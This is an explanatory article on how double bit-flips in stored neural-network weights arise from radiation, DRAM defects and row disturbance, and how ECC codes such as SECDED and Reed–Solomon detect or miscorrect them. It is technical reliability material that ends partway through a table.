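# Double bit-flip faults in neural network weights and the hardware soft errors behind them

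## Weights in memory and the errors that corrupt them

A double bit-flip is a hardware error, real or simulated, in which two of the binary digits that encode a single number change value. In research on neural networks, that number is usually a weight, a value that the network learns in training and uses every time it runs. For example, a common 16-bit format stores a weight of 0.5 as 0011100000000000. If the sixth and seventh digits from the left flip before the processor reads them, the pattern becomes 0011111000000000, and the network uses a weight of 1.5 instead. The program does not crash, and its output may be badly wrong, slightly different or exactly the same.

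To study two-bit weight faults, researchers deliberately invert two bits of one stored weight, run the network and compare the result with a clean run. In this fault model, only those two bits change. Researchers became interested in it because the common error-correcting codes (ECC) that protect computer memory can repair one wrong bit in a group but not two. These codes add extra bits to stored data so that the hardware can find or repair errors.

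A weight does its work by multiplication. Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers x, multiplies them by weights w and adds up the products, so that output j of the layer is

y_j = Σ_k x_k · w_kj

If an error turns one weight w_kj into w_kj + Δ, output y_j shifts by x_k · Δ, while the layer's other outputs keep their values. The shift is zero if the input x_k is zero, and otherwise grows with the sizes of x_k and Δ. Later layers take y_j as an input and can spread the error or dampen it. Layers like this one do most of the computation in large language models, which generate text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, put such layers' share of the computation at 94% in Llama2-7B, a model with seven billion weights.

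### From memory to arithmetic

Inference, the running of a trained model, starts from DRAM, a type of memory that stores each bit as a small electric charge. Data centres use a stacked form called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes how current graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's accelerators connect several HBM stacks to one large chip. According to NVIDIA, the top version of the H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has five stacks that together hold 80 GB and deliver over 3 terabytes per second.

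The hardware copies weights in blocks from HBM into SRAM before the arithmetic units use them. SRAM is a faster, less dense memory on the processor chip that holds each bit in a small circuit of transistors. On the H100, a weight passes through a 50 MB cache that serves the whole chip, then usually through a local memory of up to 228 KB in one of the chip's 132 processing cores, and finally into that core's registers, from which the arithmetic units take their inputs. Other accelerator designs use SRAM in much the same way. In the systolic arrays described in *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025), SRAM holds weights alongside inputs and partial results. Several copies of one weight can therefore exist at once, and a bit can flip in any of them.

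The copies differ greatly in how long they last, because models are so much larger than caches. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) considers a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, 140 GB in all. The H100's 50 MB cache could hold less than 0.04% of that. Two chip companies, Cerebras and Groq, tried to keep everything in SRAM, but language models soon outgrew it and, as Ma and Patterson recount, both companies later had to add external DRAM. The processor therefore reads all 140 GB from memory again for each token it produces. Weights typically make up 90% to 99% of the memory traffic at small and medium batch sizes.

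A mixture-of-experts model divides part of its network into many sub-networks, called experts, and reads the weights of only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek R1, which holds 670 GB of weights according to *BOOST* (2026), is one example. A corrupted weight in an expert has no effect until the model selects that expert.

A wrong weight persists because nothing overwrites it. Ma and Patterson note that weights are frozen during inference, meaning that the program reads them but never writes them. An activation, a value that the network computes on the way to its output, lasts only until the next computation replaces it. A weight with flipped bits in HBM returns the same wrong number at every read, for every token and every user whose request goes to that copy of the model, until someone reloads the model or the hardware writes back a corrected value. A flip in a cached copy disappears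 sooner, because the cache discards the copy when it needs the space and the next read fetches the intact value from HBM. NVIDIA promotes the H100's cache for keeping large portions of models for repeated access, which is plausible for small models. But when 140 GB of weights stream through a 50 MB cache, few of them can stay in the cache from one token to the next.

Experiments usually keep the error in place for a time between these cases. Sun and colleagues flip the bits before an inference begins and restore the weight after it ends. The error therefore lasts longer than most cached errors would in a large model, but not as long as an uncorrected error in HBM could.

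### Number formats

The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position in the number format. Floating-point formats divide a number into a sign bit, an exponent that sets its magnitude, and a mantissa that sets its precise value within that magnitude. The layouts below follow *Hawkeye* (2026), except for the integer format, which follows *The Weight of a Bit* (2026). Bit 0 is the rightmost, least significant bit.

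| Format | Total bits | Sign | Exponent | Mantissa or value bits | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | bit 31 | 8 bits (30–23) | 23 bits (22–0) | about ±3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP16 | 16 | bit 15 | 5 bits (14–10) | 10 bits (9–0) | ±65,504 |
| BF16 | 16 | bit 15 | 8 bits (14–7) | 7 bits (6–0) | about ±3.4 × 10^38 |
| INT8 | 8 | bit 7 | none | 7 bits (6–0) | −128 to 127 |

The hardware reads the exponent bits as a whole number e and subtracts a fixed bias, which is 15 in FP16 and 127 in FP32 and BF16. With s for the sign bit and m for the mantissa, the rule in *INT v.s. FP* (2025) for ordinary numbers is

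value = (−1)^s × 1.m × 2^(e − bias)

where 1.m is a binary fraction with an implied leading 1. If e is zero, the leading digit becomes 0 and the exponent becomes 1 − bias, which gives very small numbers. In the three formats above, an exponent made entirely of ones stands for infinity or for "not a number", the code for an undefined result.

In FP16, the weight of 0.5 from the opening example has e = 14 and all mantissa bits zero, so its value is 1.0 × 2^(−1). The two flips hit bits 10 and 9. Bit 10 is the lowest exponent bit, and flipping it raises e to 15. Bit 9 is the highest mantissa bit, and flipping it raises the factor 1.0 to 1.5. The result is 1.5 × 2^0, three times the original weight. In BF16, bits 10 and 9 both belong to the exponent, and flipping them in a weight of 0.5 lowers e from 126 to 114, which shrinks the weight to about 0.00012. Bit 14 is the highest exponent bit in both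 formats, so flipping it changes e the most.

INT8 has no exponent and offers 256 evenly spaced levels. Software converts a stored integer q into a real weight as S × (q − Z), where S is a scale and Z a zero point that engineers calibrate in advance. Converting a model from FP32 to INT8 cuts its size to a quarter. *NestedFP* (2025) describes FP16 as the de facto standard for serving language models and reports that 8-bit floating-point formats are becoming more common, so the bit layout exposed to faults varies between deployments.

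### Faults and their outcomes

A soft error is a wrong value in undamaged hardware, and writing the correct value back fixes it. A permanent fault is a physical defect, such as a memory cell that always returns 1, and rewriting does not help. To work around defective cells, the H100 can replace memory rows that have produced ECC errors with spare rows when the system boots. The two-bit weight fault is meant to model soft errors, though the network would compute the same wrong output if a defective cell supplied the same wrong bits.

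An upset is a change in a stored bit. It is a single-event upset when one ionizing particle causes it. A single event that flips several physical cells is a multi-cell upset, and if two or more of the flipped bits belong to the same word, it is also a multi-bit upset. A word here is the group of bits that memory protects with one set of check bits. A code that can correct only one error per word can repair five flipped cells if they are in five different words, but it cannot repair two in the same word.

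Many faults have no visible effect, and Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) call these masked in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*. They use "silent data corruption" for a wrong result produced without warning, and "detected unrecoverable error" for a fault that ends in a crash or a forced stop. They count any token that differs from the fault-free output as silent data corruption, while Sun and colleagues, on multiple-choice and mathematics questions, count only a wrong final answer. A fault that rewords a solution but leaves the answer correct is therefore a corruption in the first study and masked in the second, so the two studies' rates are not directly comparable.

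A detected uncorrectable error is one that the hardware notices but cannot repair. NVIDIA's *XID Errors* (2024), a manual for the messages that the company's GPU drivers write to system logs, calls message 48 "Double Bit ECC Error". The driver logs it when the GPU detects an uncorrectable error. The application also receives a report, and an operator has to reset the GPU or reboot the machine. A double-bit error in a log has therefore been detected, unlike the two-bit weight faults in experiments, which reach the network undetected.

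Such experiments are a form of fault injection, the deliberate corruption of a value to observe the effect. Chai and colleagues distinguish methods by how close they come to the hardware. A simulator of the chip's internal circuits can trace a fault from its origin, but it can run orders of magnitude slower than a real GPU, and manufacturers seldom publish the designs of recent chips. Other tools corrupt the instructions of a program running on a real GPU. The fastest method alters weights or activations in the network's own software. Experiments on two-bit weight faults in language models use this method, so software rather than a physical process determines which two bits flip.

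### From one flipped bit to two

For a long time researchers injected one flip at a time, and many still do. Chai and colleagues describe single flips as the most common form of soft error. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) gives two more reasons for using single flips. Some GPUs and some on-chip memories lack full ECC protection, and one flip is the smallest disturbance that can be used to study how an error spreads. Sun and colleagues consider two separate faults during one inference extremely unlikely, because an inference lasts only milliseconds or seconds.

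If ECC corrects every single-bit error, an experiment that flips one bit of a stored weight simulates an error that the hardware would already have removed. The two-bit model entered the study of language models for this reason. Sun and colleagues assume that ECC covers registers, caches and memory, as it does in the modern GPUs that run these models, so they inject only double flips into weights. They test both single and double flips for computational faults, which occur in the values that the network computes. In 2026, Huang and colleagues kept the single flip as their default but added a test with two random flips in the same weight, "to better reflect real-world cases".

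NVIDIA's description of the H100 lists ECC on the HBM, both levels of cache and the registers, which supports the assumption about coverage. The code is SECDED, which corrects any one wrong bit in a word and detects any two. Sun and colleagues are right that it cannot correct a double flip, but it should detect one, and the hardware would normally raise an error before the network used the weight. The fault model therefore describes a silent failure on such a chip only if the error escapes detection or arises somewhere the code does not cover. A smaller mismatch is that Huang and colleagues treat one weight as one memory word, whereas a protected word of 64 bits, a common size, holds four 16-bit weights, so two flips in it may land in different weights.

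*Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) uses a bit error rate instead of a fixed number of flips. It simulates flips in an accelerator's SRAM with a probability p that any one bit is wrong, which rises when engineers lower the supply voltage to save power. If the flips are independent, a 16-bit weight has exactly one flip with a probability of about 16p and exactly two with a probability of about 120p², because 16 bits form 120 pairs. With p at one in a million, a model of 70 billion weights would contain about 1.1 million weights with one wrong bit and about eight with two. Independent flips at low rates therefore almost never produce two-bit faults in a weight. At these rates, such faults make up an appreciable share of errors only when a common cause flips both bits, such as a single event that affects neighbouring cells.

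## How hardware flips two bits of the same word

### From a particle to a flipped bit

One particle of radiation can flip two neighbouring memory cells. Near the ground, alpha particles and neutrons matter most. Alpha particles, which are helium nuclei, come from traces of radioactive material in the chip and its packaging. Neutrons come from cosmic rays, high-energy particles from space that set off cascades of secondary particles in the atmosphere. Some of these neutrons reach the ground and pass through roofs and walls.

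An alpha particle has an electric charge, so it knocks electrons loose along its path through the silicon. Neutrons have no charge, and most cross a chip without effect. Occasionally one hits a silicon nucleus, and the charged fragments of the collision leave their own tracks of loose electrons, often denser than an alpha particle's. Slow neutrons can also cause errors if the chip contains boron, because a boron nucleus that absorbs a neutron splits into an alpha particle and a lithium nucleus.

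A charged particle passing through silicon frees roughly one electron for every 3.6 electronvolts of energy it deposits. An alpha particle of 5.4 million electronvolts (MeV), a typical energy in laboratory tests, therefore frees about 1.5 million electrons before it stops, with a combined charge of about 240 femtocoulombs (fC). Most of this charge never reaches a sensitive part of a circuit, but a small fraction can be enough to flip a bit. Engineers call the smallest collected charge that changes a stored bit the critical charge. Chatterjee (2020), in *From MOSFETs to FinFETs*, cites simulations in which the critical charge of a flip-flop, a circuit that holds one bit inside a processor's logic, was 1.8 fC in the 28-nm manufacturing generation and 0.9 fC at 16 nm. The 16-nm value is less than half a percent of the charge that the alpha particle frees.

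An SRAM cell stores its bit in a loop of two amplifiers, each of which holds the other in its current state. If a strike pulls one side of the loop to the wrong voltage for long enough, the other side follows and the loop settles in the opposite state. In DRAM, charge collected from the strike changes the charge stored in the cell, and the next read returns the wrong bit. Both are soft errors because the strike doesn't damage the cell.

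Bits stored in smaller transistors take less charge to flip, but smaller transistors are harder to hit and collect less of the charge around them. For a long time the second effect was stronger. Chatterjee reports that the error rate per bit fell with each SRAM generation, although the rate per chip stayed roughly constant because chips held more bits. *Characterization of Single Event Effects at Advanced FinFET Technology Nodes* found that the per-bit decline ended at 5 nm. At normal voltage, 5-nm circuits were 148% more sensitive to alpha particles and 168% more sensitive to slow neutrons than the same designs at 7 nm.

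### When one particle flips several cells

The freed electrons spread into a cloud whose size depends on the particle and the silicon, and hardly at all on the size of the memory cells. An SRAM cell covered about 0.074 square micrometres at 16 nm and covers about 0.021 at 5 nm, so the same cloud now reaches three to four times as many cells. If several cells each collect more than their critical charge, a multi-cell upset occurs. The cloud can also disturb the voltage of the well, the silicon region that holds many transistors, and briefly switch on current paths in several cells at once.

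Changes in transistor design have counteracted this. From about the 16-nm generation on, manufacturers have built transistors as thin fins that stand above the silicon surface (FinFETs), so charge from below can enter only through a narrow connection. Chatterjee reports that multi-cell upsets made up a smaller share of alpha-particle errors in 16-nm FinFET memory than in earlier flat designs, even though the FinFET cells were closer together and easier to flip.

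At 5 nm, the share of upsets that flip more than one cell varies widely with the particle and the supply voltage. *Evaluation of Multi-Cell Upsets at the 5-nm Bulk FinFET Technology Node* reports that at the normal voltage of 750 millivolts, alpha particles caused both multi-cell and multi-bit upsets in two SRAM designs, but neither kind in flip-flop registers. Lower voltages make such upsets more common because each cell holds less charge. Below 550 millivolts, multi-cell upsets account for more than 15% of the errors that alpha particles cause in 5-nm SRAM. For 14-MeV neutrons, which produce denser tracks, about half of all events at 550 millivolts flip more than one cell.

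Memory layout makes a multi-cell upset less likely to flip two bits of the same word. SRAM cells form a grid, and the hardware reads cells in the same row together, so cells in the same column belong to different words. In 5-nm SRAM, clusters of flipped cells stretch mainly along the columns, because neighbours in a column share a well, while charge moving along a row has to cross the boundaries between wells. Most of the extra flips therefore land in other words.

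Designers deal with clusters of flips along a row by interleaving, which means alternating the bits of several words. Suppose a row holds four words, A, B, C and D. Without interleaving, all the bits of A come first, and a strike on two neighbouring cells will usually flip two bits of one word. With interleaving, the order is A1, B1, C1, D1, A2, B2, C2, D2 and so on. A strike on B1 and C1 then leaves one wrong bit in each of two words, and a single-error-correcting code can repair both. A cluster must span five cells, from A1 to A2, to flip two bits of word A. Wider spacing gives more protection but makes the memory somewhat slower and increases its power use, so designers need to know how far real clusters extend.

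NVIDIA measures soft errors in neutron beams. In *Soft Error Rate Test Methodology for Advance Process Nodes under Neutron Beam*, Gupta, Lo and Callegari (2024) describe tests at ChipIR, a British facility whose beam is about a billion times as intense as the natural neutron flux. They write a known pattern into SRAM test chips, leave the chips in the beam for five minutes and map every wrong bit. They use special-purpose chips because, when a whole computer with a GPU is in the beam, other components fail too. Their error rates count events rather than bits because one event can flip several bits. NVIDIA uses the results to check its interleaving and to decide how much ECC a design needs. When one particle flips two bits of a word holding a weight in a cache or other on-chip SRAM, the most likely explanation is therefore that it upset a cluster of cells wider than the designers allowed for.

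### Why chance cannot explain the pairs

Two separate particles could also hit the same word, but the second would have to arrive before the hardware repaired the damage from the first. Many servers limit this time by scrubbing, which means periodically reading through memory and writing back corrected data. Let r be the rate at which any one bit flips, T the time between scrubs and n the number of bits in a word. A given bit flips during one interval with a probability of about rT, and the word contains C(n,2) = n(n − 1)/2 pairs of bits. The probability of two independent flips is therefore about

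P(two independent flips) ≈ C(n,2) · (rT)²

A common word has 64 data bits and 8 check bits, so n = 72 and there are 2,556 pairs of bits. With an illustrative r of 10^(−12) per hour and daily scrubbing, rT is 2.4 × 10^(−11) and the probability is about 1.5 × 10^(−18) per word per day.

Now suppose that 1% of strikes flip two bits of the word they hit. The word suffers a strike with a probability of about n · rT, so

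P(two flips from one strike) ≈ 0.01 · n · rT ≈ 1.7 × 10^(−11)

A single strike flipping two bits of the same word is about 12 million times as likely as two separate strikes each flipping one. This figure assumes that 1% of strikes flip two bits of the same word, but single strikes would still be the main source of such pairs even if only one in a hundred million did.

Memory makers rarely publish r, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. *Hard Data on Soft Errors* (2009), an early study of errors in GPUs, cites estimates from 5 × 10^(−14) to 4 × 10^(−7) errors per bit per hour. At the top of that range, a single strike is still about 29 times as likely as a coincidence to cause the pair. The gap widens at lower rates because the probability of a coincidence falls with the square of r, while the probability of a single strike flipping both bits falls only in proportion to r. Model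 weights can stay in memory for a long time without a rewrite, but even with a year between scrubs and r at 10^(−12), a single strike is about 32,000 times as likely as a coincidence.

### Neutron tests of stacked memory

The calculation does not show how often one particle flips two bits of a word in DRAM, where most weights are stored. A beam test can measure this directly, but Boixaderas, Bartolome and colleagues (2024), in *DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays*, count only three published beam studies of DRAM or HBM in the last couple of decades.

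In *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM*, Sullivan, Saxena and colleagues (2021) exposed a data-centre GPU with HBM2, the second generation of high-bandwidth memory, to high-energy neutrons. Some of the errors they recorded were not soft errors. The intense beam had damaged memory cells, which then produced wrong bits intermittently. Counting each of these errors as a new upset would overstate the soft error rate. Repeated errors at the same address can reveal damaged cells, because separate particles rarely hit the same cell twice. Sullivan and colleagues filtered out the errors from damaged cells and published guidance so that other beam tests could do the same.

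Multi-bit errors remained after the filtering, and the wrong bits tended to lie close together, which Sullivan and colleagues attribute to the internal structure of HBM2. They found the patterns regular enough to design new error-correcting codes around them. These neutron-beam results are the most direct evidence that radiation can cause multi-bit errors in the type of memory that holds model weights, but they do not show what share of the errors in an ordinary data centre neutrons cause.

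### Failing drivers and vertical connections

Much of a DRAM chip consists of circuits that each serve many cells, so one failed circuit can corrupt many bits at once. To read a row, the chip raises the voltage on the word line, a wire that runs along the row. Manufacturers divide long word lines into shorter sub-wordlines, each with its own driver circuit. A weak or broken driver affects every cell on its sub-wordline.

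*Cerberus* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that each access to DDR5, the current standard for server memory, takes 8 bits from each of several small blocks of cells. Neighbouring blocks share a driver, so one defective driver can corrupt up to 16 bits of a single access, or from about 8 to 32 depending on the chip's design. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 32 bits for a typical driver in HBM3, the H100's generation of memory, and adds that these drivers run at raised voltages that wear them out faster. Thirty-two bits is the size of two 16-bit weights. Some of those bits may still be correct, so a failing driver could produce two wrong bits, but it could equally produce ten or twenty.

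A column fault usually does less harm to any one word than a row fault does. Kim and colleagues note that a column fault typically flips one bit per access, whereas a row fault can flip several. They also note that as cells shrink, permanent and intermittent faults from wear and manufacturing variation increasingly outnumber soft errors.

HBM stacks memory chips and connects them with thousands of vertical wires called through-silicon vias, which ordinary DRAM lacks. These wires carry data, commands and power. *Removing Obstacles before Breaking Through the Memory Wall* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studied failures in more than 60,000 HBM2 chips in nineteen data centres over two years. It mapped the errors in each bank, a block of memory with its own rows and columns. Of the 1,430 banks with errors, half had errors at only one location, 29% had errors along columns, and only 5% had errors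 along rows. Earlier studies of conventional DRAM had found mostly row patterns. Wu and colleagues suspect that failed vertical connections explain the difference, though faulty sense amplifiers, the circuits that read out the columns, would produce similar patterns.

Their logs also separate errors that ECC could correct from those it could not. During normal operation, 229 chips produced 3,334 uncorrectable errors. After a bank had one such error, its next one followed within an hour in 83% of cases. A broken part would keep failing like this, but independent particle strikes would not hit the same bank again so quickly. Wu and colleagues therefore attribute most uncorrectable errors to hardware faults. They attribute correctable errors typically to soft errors caused by heavy memory access.

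### Disturbance from repeated row accesses

DRAM cells leak charge and need regular refreshing to keep their contents. Opening a row slightly speeds up the leakage in the rows next to it. If a program opens the same row often enough between two refreshes, cells in the neighbouring rows can lose their bits. Researchers call this row disturbance, or Rowhammer when someone provokes it on purpose. It can happen without radiation or a defective part, and HBM2 chips are also susceptible.

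In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured how often deliberate disturbance flips two bits of one word. They tested four NVIDIA workstation GPU models with GDDR6 graphics memory, and switched ECC off to see the uncorrected flips. Across four banks on each GPU, they found 387 words of 16 bytes with two flipped bits and two with three flipped bits. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips.

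The argument against coincidence does not hold here, because the flips were so dense. Lin and colleagues counted between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, or roughly 190,000 in all the banks they tested. Scattering that many flips at random over the same amount of memory would put two in the same word about 330 times. The observed number is only a little higher, so most of these double flips need no common cause beyond the disturbance itself. Ordinary programs do not produce flips nearly this densely, so the result shows that an attacker can create two-bit errors but gives little indication of how often they happen by accident.

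### Cosmic rays in the error logs

Papers on two-bit faults often cite cosmic rays as the reason to expect them. If cosmic rays caused many memory errors, large computers should log more errors when more neutrons reach the ground. Boixaderas and colleagues looked for this link in two systems in Barcelona. The larger was MareNostrum 3, a supercomputer with more than 25,000 DDR3 memory modules. Between October 2014 and November 2016, it logged 4.5 million corrected errors and 71 uncorrected ones. The other was Mont-Blanc, a prototype built from mobile-phone parts, whose memory had no error correction. A program wrote known values to its idle memory, checked them later, and found 25 million errors in a year.

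The researchers took neutron counts from a monitoring station 470 km away, after checking that they rose and fell with those from a second station in Rome. They calculated rank correlations between neutron counts and errors for every combination of manufacturer, error type, time window and part of the machine that the data allowed. For MareNostrum 3, they ran 671,404 tests for corrected errors and 2,352 for uncorrected ones. With so many tests, some would look significant by chance, so they corrected for false discoveries.

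No test on uncorrected errors remained significant. Among corrected errors, 40 tests showed a strong positive correlation, but 36 of these came from three memory modules whose errors recurred up to thousands of times in a few cells, as errors caused by a defect do. Corrected errors that occurred only once in a cell, with no others in the same row or column, are the most likely to come from radiation, but they showed no significant correlation of even moderate strength. The researchers also trained a model to predict corrected errors, and it did no better with the real neutron counts than with the same counts in shuffled order.

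Boixaderas and colleagues re-examined an earlier claim about multi-bit errors. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues, who had collected the Mont-Blanc data, had noticed that these errors peaked when the sun was highest and concluded that cosmic rays caused most of them. But neutron counts do not vary with the time of day. Boixaderas and colleagues also found that a few bad modules can create a peak at a particular hour. When they removed the 1% of MareNostrum 3 modules with the most errors, some of the peaks moved to other hours.

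The study has limits, some of which it acknowledges. Both machines stood only 100 metres above sea level, where the atmosphere blocks most of the particles, and the study recommends repeating the analysis at higher sites. DDR3 memory is also several generations old, and neither machine had stacked memory.

Another weakness is that the neutron counts hardly changed. They were usually between 70 and 72 per second, a spread of about 3%. Even if neutrons had caused all 71 uncorrected errors, a 3% change would have added or removed only about two, too few for any statistical test to detect. The corrected errors are far more numerous, but faulty modules could add thousands in an hour and hide a small effect. The missing correlation is therefore weak evidence that neutrons play no part. The repeated failures of the same cells are better evidence that something else causes most of the errors.

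Machines at high altitude offer a stronger test, because the neutron flux rises steeply with height. El-Sayed and Schroeder had already studied machines at Los Alamos, more than 2,000 metres up, and found that uncorrected DRAM errors did not increase in months with more neutrons and, if anything, decreased. They suggested that cosmic rays might mostly cause errors that ECC corrects. Boixaderas and colleagues agree that modern codes would probably correct the vast majority of such errors, so they included corrected errors in their own analysis. They found no link there either.

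Radiation is a more plausible source of errors in the SRAM of caches and registers, where interleaving separates bits of the same word, than in the DRAM that holds most weights. Sridharan and colleagues found significantly more SRAM errors in a supercomputer at Los Alamos than in one at Oak Ridge, about 2,000 metres lower, and concluded that cosmic rays caused most of them. Boixaderas and colleagues object that nobody has checked this against neutron counts, and two machines can differ in more than altitude. Still, the comparison involves a much larger change in neutron flux than the Barcelona data do.

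### Double-bit errors in GPU fleets

GPU error records are more relevant to language models, which usually run on GPUs. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) examines the logs of Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge with 27,756 NVIDIA V100 GPUs. SECDED protects the GPUs' HBM2 memory, and the logs contain 295 double-bit errors between January 2020 and May 2022, about one every three days across the whole machine.

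The 295 errors all came from 112 GPUs. If they had struck at random, they would have hit about 293 different GPUs. One GPU had more than a tenth of the errors, and on GPUs with repeated errors, the median time between consecutive errors was 20 hours. When the researchers discarded any error that came within five days of another on the same GPU, only 166 remained. Oles and colleagues suggest that small manufacturing differences make some chips prone to these errors. In some runs of repeated errors, the GPU may also have been unable to take a bad region of memory out of use.

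They then compared conditions before each error with those at randomly chosen moments. In the 15 minutes before a double-bit error, the range of the GPU's power consumption was 33 watts wider on average. Of 90 measurements, this was the only one to pass a strict test for significance, and it barely passed (a p-value of 0.00056 against a threshold of 0.00057). Higher temperatures showed no clear effect of their own. Sudden changes in power might disturb the memory, or a demanding program might cause both the power swings and the errors through heavy memory access.

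A GPU's history was more informative than its recent workload. A model used to distinguish the moments before errors from ordinary moments scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Among GPUs that had already had a double-bit error, the same method scored 0.84. That group had only 84 examples, so the exact figure is uncertain, but like the streaks, it suggests that the weakness lies in particular chips.

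Newer hardware still produces such errors. According to Ko and colleagues, Meta used 16,384 H100 GPUs during 54 days of training Llama 3, a language model with 405 billion parameters, and attributed 72 unexpected interruptions to uncorrectable errors in the GPUs' HBM3 memory. That is one every 18 hours for the cluster, or about one per GPU every 34 years. Summit's rate was about one per GPU every 224 years, but an H100 has five times as much memory as Summit's 16 GB GPUs, so the H100 rate per gigabyte is only about a third higher. The comparison is rough, because Meta counted interrupted jobs and Oles and colleagues counted every logged error.

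The illustrative rate of 10^(−12) flips per bit per hour is probably far too high for Meta's HBM3 memory. At that rate, with daily scrubbing, chance would have produced about 0.01 double flips in the whole cluster over the 54 days. Strikes that flip a pair, assumed to be 1% of all strikes, would have produced about 150,000, far more than Meta's figure of 72. HBM3 corrects many errors internally before they reach the GPU, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. A lower rate would make coincidences even rarer.

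Fleet-wide averages can mislead about how unreliable the typical chip is. Ko and colleagues estimate that HBM2 produces 35 errors per device each month, about 500 times the 0.07 for DDR4, the conventional server memory of the same period. They caution that the platforms and workloads differed. The HBM2 figure comes from the data centres that Wu and colleagues studied, where 808 of more than 60,000 chips, or about 1.3%, produced all 466 million corrected errors. The average therefore mostly reflects a small number of faulty chips that produced errors repeatedly.

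### Neural networks in orbit

Outside the atmosphere, radiation is a much stronger reason to study multi-bit errors. Small satellites increasingly run neural networks, often on commercial parts whose memory has no ECC. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, simulate the effect of radiation on weights stored as 8-bit integers. In their model, each strike flips a run of m neighbouring bits at a random place in memory, and the probability of a run of length m is proportional to m^(−2.2).

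The exponent was chosen so that 33% of strikes would flip more than one bit, to match a multi-cell share from another group's radiation simulator. With this exponent, 67% of strikes flip one bit, about 15% flip exactly two, and 18% flip three or more. Two-bit faults would then be the most common multi-bit errors but make up less than half of them.

To get these proportions, Ma and Bloom apply the share of strikes that flip several physical cells to neighbouring bits in the stored weights. This is correct only if neighbouring cells hold neighbouring bits. In interleaved memory, many of these strikes would flip single bits in several different words, so the proportions would be too high.

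## What error-correcting codes do with two flipped bits

### Parity checks and the syndrome

A parity bit is the simplest protection for stored data. The hardware sets it so that a group of bits contains an even number of ones. If one bit flips, the count becomes odd and the check fails, but it doesn't identify which bit is wrong. If two bits flip, the count stays even and the check passes.

Hamming codes, named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, use overlapping parity checks to locate a wrong bit. A small one stores four data bits in a seven-bit word. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits, and positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold data. Each check bit keeps the number of ones even in its own group:

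- check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

When the hardware reads the word, it repeats the checks and adds up the numbers of the checks that fail. The sum is called the syndrome, and it is zero if every check passes. If only bit 5 is wrong, checks 1 and 4 fail, the syndrome is 5, and the decoder flips bit 5 back.

Suppose the data bits are 1011, which the code stores as 0110011, and bits 3 and 5 flip. The word is now 0100111. Check 1 covers both positions, so the two flips cancel and it passes. Of the two flipped positions, check 2 covers only 3 and check 4 covers only 5, so both checks fail and the syndrome is 6. A single flip at position 6 would give the same syndrome, so the decoder inverts bit 6, which had not flipped. Engineers call this a miscorrection. The result, 0100101, passes all three checks but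 has three wrong bits. The data now read 0101, and the hardware has recorded a successful repair.

In general, the decoder works with a matrix H that has one column for each bit of the word. If the vector e marks the flipped bits, the syndrome, as Kim and colleagues write it, is

s = H · eᵀ

This formula does not include the stored data, so whether two flips cause a miscorrection depends on their positions, not on the weight's value. In the seven-bit code, every pair causes one, because each nonzero syndrome matches a bit position. Longer codes usually have some syndromes that match no position. When two flips produce one of these, the decoder detects an error that it cannot correct.

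### How SECDED recognizes a pair

SECDED adds one more parity bit, which covers the whole word. One flip makes this overall check fail, but two flips cancel out, so it passes. With bits 3 and 5 wrong, the syndrome is still 6, but the overall check passes. A single flip cannot produce that combination, so the decoder changes nothing and reports an uncorrectable error. The decoder detects double flips this way for every pair of positions.

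Three flips make the overall check fail, just as one flip does. If bits 3, 5 and 7 are wrong, the syndrome is 1, so the decoder inverts bit 1 and leaves four wrong bits without a warning. In this small code, the decoder miscorrects every set of three flips.

Longer codes detect more of the larger errors because they leave more syndromes unused. In the common word of 64 data bits and 8 check bits, designers usually give each position a syndrome with an odd number of ones, which uses 72 of the 128 such syndromes. Three flips also produce an odd number of ones, so their syndrome matches that of a single flip about 56% of the time, close to the 55% that Kim and colleagues cite from earlier work. GPU memory has 16 check bits for each block of 256 data bits, so only 272 of the 65,536 possible syndromes stand for a single flip. Ko and colleagues say such a code detects about 99.6% of larger errors.

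### Symbol codes

Faults often damage neighbouring bits together, so some codes treat a group of neighbouring bits as one symbol and repair the whole symbol, however many of its bits are wrong. Most of them are Reed–Solomon codes, which handle each symbol as a number in a finite number system. To correct one wrong symbol, such a code needs two check symbols. If an error e changes the symbol at position i, the two checks yield

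S₀ = e and S₁ = e · αⁱ

where α is a fixed number whose powers label the positions. S₀ is the error itself, and the ratio S₁/S₀ gives its position. The decoder then removes e from that symbol, whether e consists of one flipped bit or sixteen.

The decoder can therefore correct both flips if they fall in the same symbol. If they fall in different symbols, the ratio usually gives a position that the word does not use, so the decoder detects the error. Sometimes, however, it gives the position of a third symbol, which the decoder then corrupts.

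The risk of miscorrection depends on symbol size. With 8-bit symbols, a GPU memory block occupies 34 of 255 possible positions, so about 13% of two-symbol errors lead to a miscorrection. Ko and colleagues report a consistent detection rate of about 86.8%, and add that vendors often prefer SECDED because it detects more. With 16-bit symbols, a 19-symbol word occupies so few of the 65,535 possible positions that the decoder detects about 99.97% of errors in several symbols.

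A code can also combine both approaches. Sullivan and colleagues compared binary and symbol codes designed for the error patterns from their neutron tests. With no more check bits than SECDED, the new codes reduced the risk of silent data corruption by up to five orders of magnitude and the number of uncorrectable errors by a factor of up to 7.87.

### Uncorrectable and silent errors

Sun and colleagues inject two flips because ECC cannot correct them, but a pair that SECDED detects normally causes a failed request or a delay rather than a wrong answer. The table shows how the outcome of two flips in the same protected word varies with the kind of protection.

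| Protection | What the decoder does | What the network receives |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | A weight with two wrong bits, and no warning |
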